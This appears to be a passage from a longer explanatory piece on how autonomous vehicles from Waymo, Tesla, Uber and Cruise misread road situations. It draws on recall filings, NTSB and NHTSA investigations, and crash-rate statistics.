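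Police said the girl hit by a Waymo robotaxi had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). But there was plenty of context to suggest a child might appear. The car had just dropped off its passenger at the stop sign in front of the school.

### Whether 17 mph suited the street

The car was travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo wrote that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked hard and hit her at under 6 mph. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

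Waymo's post doesn't name the model. According to a press article from June, *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), it was the company's previous one. That is almost certainly NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, which its developers at Waymo describe in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues). NIEON simulates when an attentive person would react to a sudden danger and how they would brake or steer. It copies everything before the danger, including the speed, from the driverless car, so the modelled human in Santa Monica was presumably already doing 17 mph beside the queue.

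The 14 mph figure may well be right as a comparison of braking. If both drivers brake at 6 m/s², the one who hits her at 6 mph rather than 14 started braking about a third of a second earlier. NIEON is also a demanding standard, since no real driver is always attentive.

But the figure can't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed, because the comparison assumes both drivers were going that fast. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish collision avoidance, which is last-moment emergency braking or steering, from conflict avoidance, which includes keeping to the speed limit and allowing for blocked views. NHTSA's investigation is largely about conflict avoidance, since the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school during drop-off hours.

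Going by Waymo's own speeds, the car would apparently have stopped just short of the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre, so the braking that slowed this car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped one that began at √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. The modelled human brakes later, and would have had to be driving at less than about 10 mph to stop in time. These results are approximate because the speeds are rounded and real brakes take a moment to reach full force. A slower car would also have arrived later, which might have given the girl time to get clear. She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost got across.

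The car hit her in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash. That is possible, but the published speeds don't establish it. Hard braking from 17 to 6 mph takes about 4 metres, so a car leaving the school zone at 15 mph would have had up to 8 metres to reach 17, which requires only fairly gentle acceleration. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the car's speed inside the school zone.

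On the evidence so far, 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour. Passing 100 metres of queued cars at 12 mph would have taken only 5.5 seconds longer, and the Waymo had no passenger to delay. In Waymo's defence, 17 mph was well below the speed limit at the point of impact, and many people would have driven faster.

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a better tool for examining this question, a model called ReD, for "Reference Driver" (Waymo, 2026). It is based on research with the Delft University of Technology that appears in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a danger and avoids it in advance. A simulation that started before the car reached the queue and let ReD choose its own speed would be a fairer test of the car's caution, but Waymo didn't report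 one in its announcement.

### School buses and a rule about giving way

American school buses have hinged stop signs, called stop arms, that swing out while children get on or off. On many roads, traffic in both directions must then stop. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the next month. According to the agency's description, quoted in School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing*, the car came from a side street and stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off.

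The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 similar violations by late November. In one of them, a student was still in the road when the car passed, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

On 10 December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives enough detail to reconstruct the failure:

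1. The car detected the school bus and slowed or stopped for it.
2. A software release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September had changed how the car predicted what other road users meant to do. The software now sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way.
3. An older feature made the car clear the way for priority vehicles, including buses.
4. The car drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

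The feature in step 3 is useful when a bus is trying to pull out, but it became dangerous here because the prediction in step 2 was wrong. The car was already responding correctly when the software abandoned that response, so a better camera wouldn't have helped. Siri's software similarly had the right intent and then replaced it with an alarm.

Waymo traced the first known case of its cars illegally passing a school bus to 22 September, identified the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before the formal recall. The company linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It believed its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

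### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The violations continued after the update. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.

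A driverless car was the first vehicle to stop at a school bus. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, whose staff answer questions from driverless cars but do not steer them. A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

Asking was the right step for the car, but as in the timer example, it can be useless if the answer is unreliable. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent said no or published what the agent could see.

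The question's wording may have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Asking "Is a stop arm extended?" would have directed the agent to the most important fact, and a question about the lights could have followed.

The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in the harm they can cause. If the remote agent wrongly says yes, an empty car waits a little longer. If the agent wrongly says no, the car drives past children who may be crossing. A designer could therefore let a remote answer keep a car waiting but never release it while the car's own sensors detect an extended stop arm. This safety gate would be like the one Lynk & Co added for headlights, and it would help only if the car's software could recognise the arm. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car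 companies use remote assistance.

Human drivers also wrongly passed the bus that morning. Of the six vehicles that passed it, five were ordinary passenger vehicles, and four of those went by before the agent answered. The NTSB doesn't say whether their behavior affected the agent or the software, but it could have misled either one. In one of the simulation studies, a car treats another driver's failure to slow down as a sign that the way is clear. At this bus stop, that inference would have been wrong all four times.

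### Whether the recall worked

By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

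The number of later incidents doesn't by itself show that the update had no effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before Waymo completed the fix, and the query opened almost a year later. Most of the violations could therefore have come after the fix even if they had become much rarer. Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, and because schools close for the summer.

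The January case suggests another explanation. The recall filing attributes the fault to a prediction that the car was blocking the bus, but on 12 January the car moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. An update could have fixed the prediction fault without stopping wrong answers from causing violations. NHTSA says it will look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the NTSB's final report on the Austin violations to take 12 to 24 months.

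### Floodwater, closed lanes and poor visibility

Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026 over cars that responded wrongly to the road ahead. In May, it recalled 3,791 driving systems because a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane, slow down and drive into the water anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the lane as "potentially untraversable". The water's surface hides its depth, so the car has incomplete input even with a clear view.

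In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because a car might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). Maps can miss temporary changes such as closures, and apart from the cones, a closed lane may look like any other. Every vehicle capable of driverless operation had new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Unlike a driverless car, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) needs a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), into how the system responds when conditions such as glare or fog make the road hard to see. The agency has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The inquiry now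 covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

The suspected fault is that the system may not detect impaired cameras, and so may not warn the driver in time. It may then treat the road as empty because it detects nothing, as in the stop-sign example. Tesla made an update to address the problem, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

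A separate inquiry is closer to the stop-sign case. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla about alleged traffic violations and about how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. If an official record of a case involving a partly hidden stop sign does emerge, this inquiry is a likely source.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The Santa Monica and Austin investigations are still open, but the investigation of an older crash is complete. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report, from November 2019, describes how the software's classification of her changed.

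| Seconds before impact | Software's reading | Predicted movement or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, moving into the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Slowing begins, alarm sounds |

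The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which was more than enough time to stop from about 44 mph. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it couldn't calculate that she was moving steadily across the road, and it treated her as stationary.

The software also could not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The correct reading was missing from its list, as "20 seconds" was in the timer example. Uber's engineers had used distance from a crosswalk to rule out pedestrians, when they should only have treated them as less likely there.

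The one-second pause was meant to prevent needless emergency braking. It also slowed the car's reactions, and Uber's design assumed that the person in the driver's seat would step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

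### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her.

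Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars that November. In its filing with NHTSA, the company said the cars could try to pull over after a crash when they should stay where they were.

Partial occlusion did play a role in this crash. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had captured the woman's feet and lower legs while the rest of her was out of view. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. Because its model of the scene contained no person, it treated pulling over as safe.

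Cruise's rule, like Waymo's rule about priority vehicles, is meant to stop driverless cars from blocking traffic, a common complaint about them. In both cases, the software misread the situation and set a stationary car moving again. Once a car has stopped, waiting unnecessarily is usually less harmful than driving off by mistake, so the software should need stronger evidence to move than to stay put.

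### How often cars misread the road

An investigation can establish how what a car's sensors detected led to what the car did. But investigated cases, like complaints about voice assistants, are not a random sample, so they can't give a failure rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 75 self-driving incidents from press reports with the collision reports that California requires. Agreement between the two series was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

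Official counts vary too, depending on what they include. The Texas Tribune reports that Austin has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including near misses and blocked traffic. The city recorded two collisions involving them in 2024, while federal figures for Austin that year show nearly two dozen.

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. NHTSA said that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers in the United States have a police-reported collision about once every half a million miles, so human drivers would have about four in that weekly distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that an analysis by Teoh and colleagues (2026) found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars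 than for human drivers in the same areas and years. In its own comparison, Waymo reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than a human benchmark.

These are strong results, and the cases above don't contradict them. A fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still misread school buses. The school-bus violations barely affect its crash rate, because passing a bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash.

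Jang's own study looks at the kinds of crashes automated cars have, which requires no mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1. A car that often failed to detect stopped traffic would have a much higher ratio, so the low ratio is indirect evidence that such failures rarely end in a crash. But sudden or unexpected stops also lower the ratio, because they cause other drivers to hit the car from behind, as the pickup did in San Francisco.

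Injury figures also have to be corrected for empty cars. Many driverless cars are empty, as the cars in Santa Monica and Austin were, so fewer people can be hurt. Among the more serious crashes Jang examined, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human driver. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about two fifths of the difference.

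Crash reports would also be hard to search for misread signs because the companies write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions by type of crash and by which vehicle struck the other. Data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because it relied on the company's account. A search for hidden signs would likewise depend on whether the company had mentioned the obstruction.

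The rate at which cars misread school buses should be calculated from the number of stopped buses they meet. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, but many of those buses may be moving. For example, if the cars met 5,000 stopped buses in a week and cameras recorded two violations, the recorded rate would be one in 2,500. The true rate would be higher if some buses had no camera.

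That rate would also have to be calculated separately for each software release. The 2025 fault appeared when one release spread through the fleet, so an average over the 100 million earlier miles would not have revealed it. According to Waymo's recall filing, its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing stopped buses, so the company evidently measures this, but the filing doesn't include the figures.
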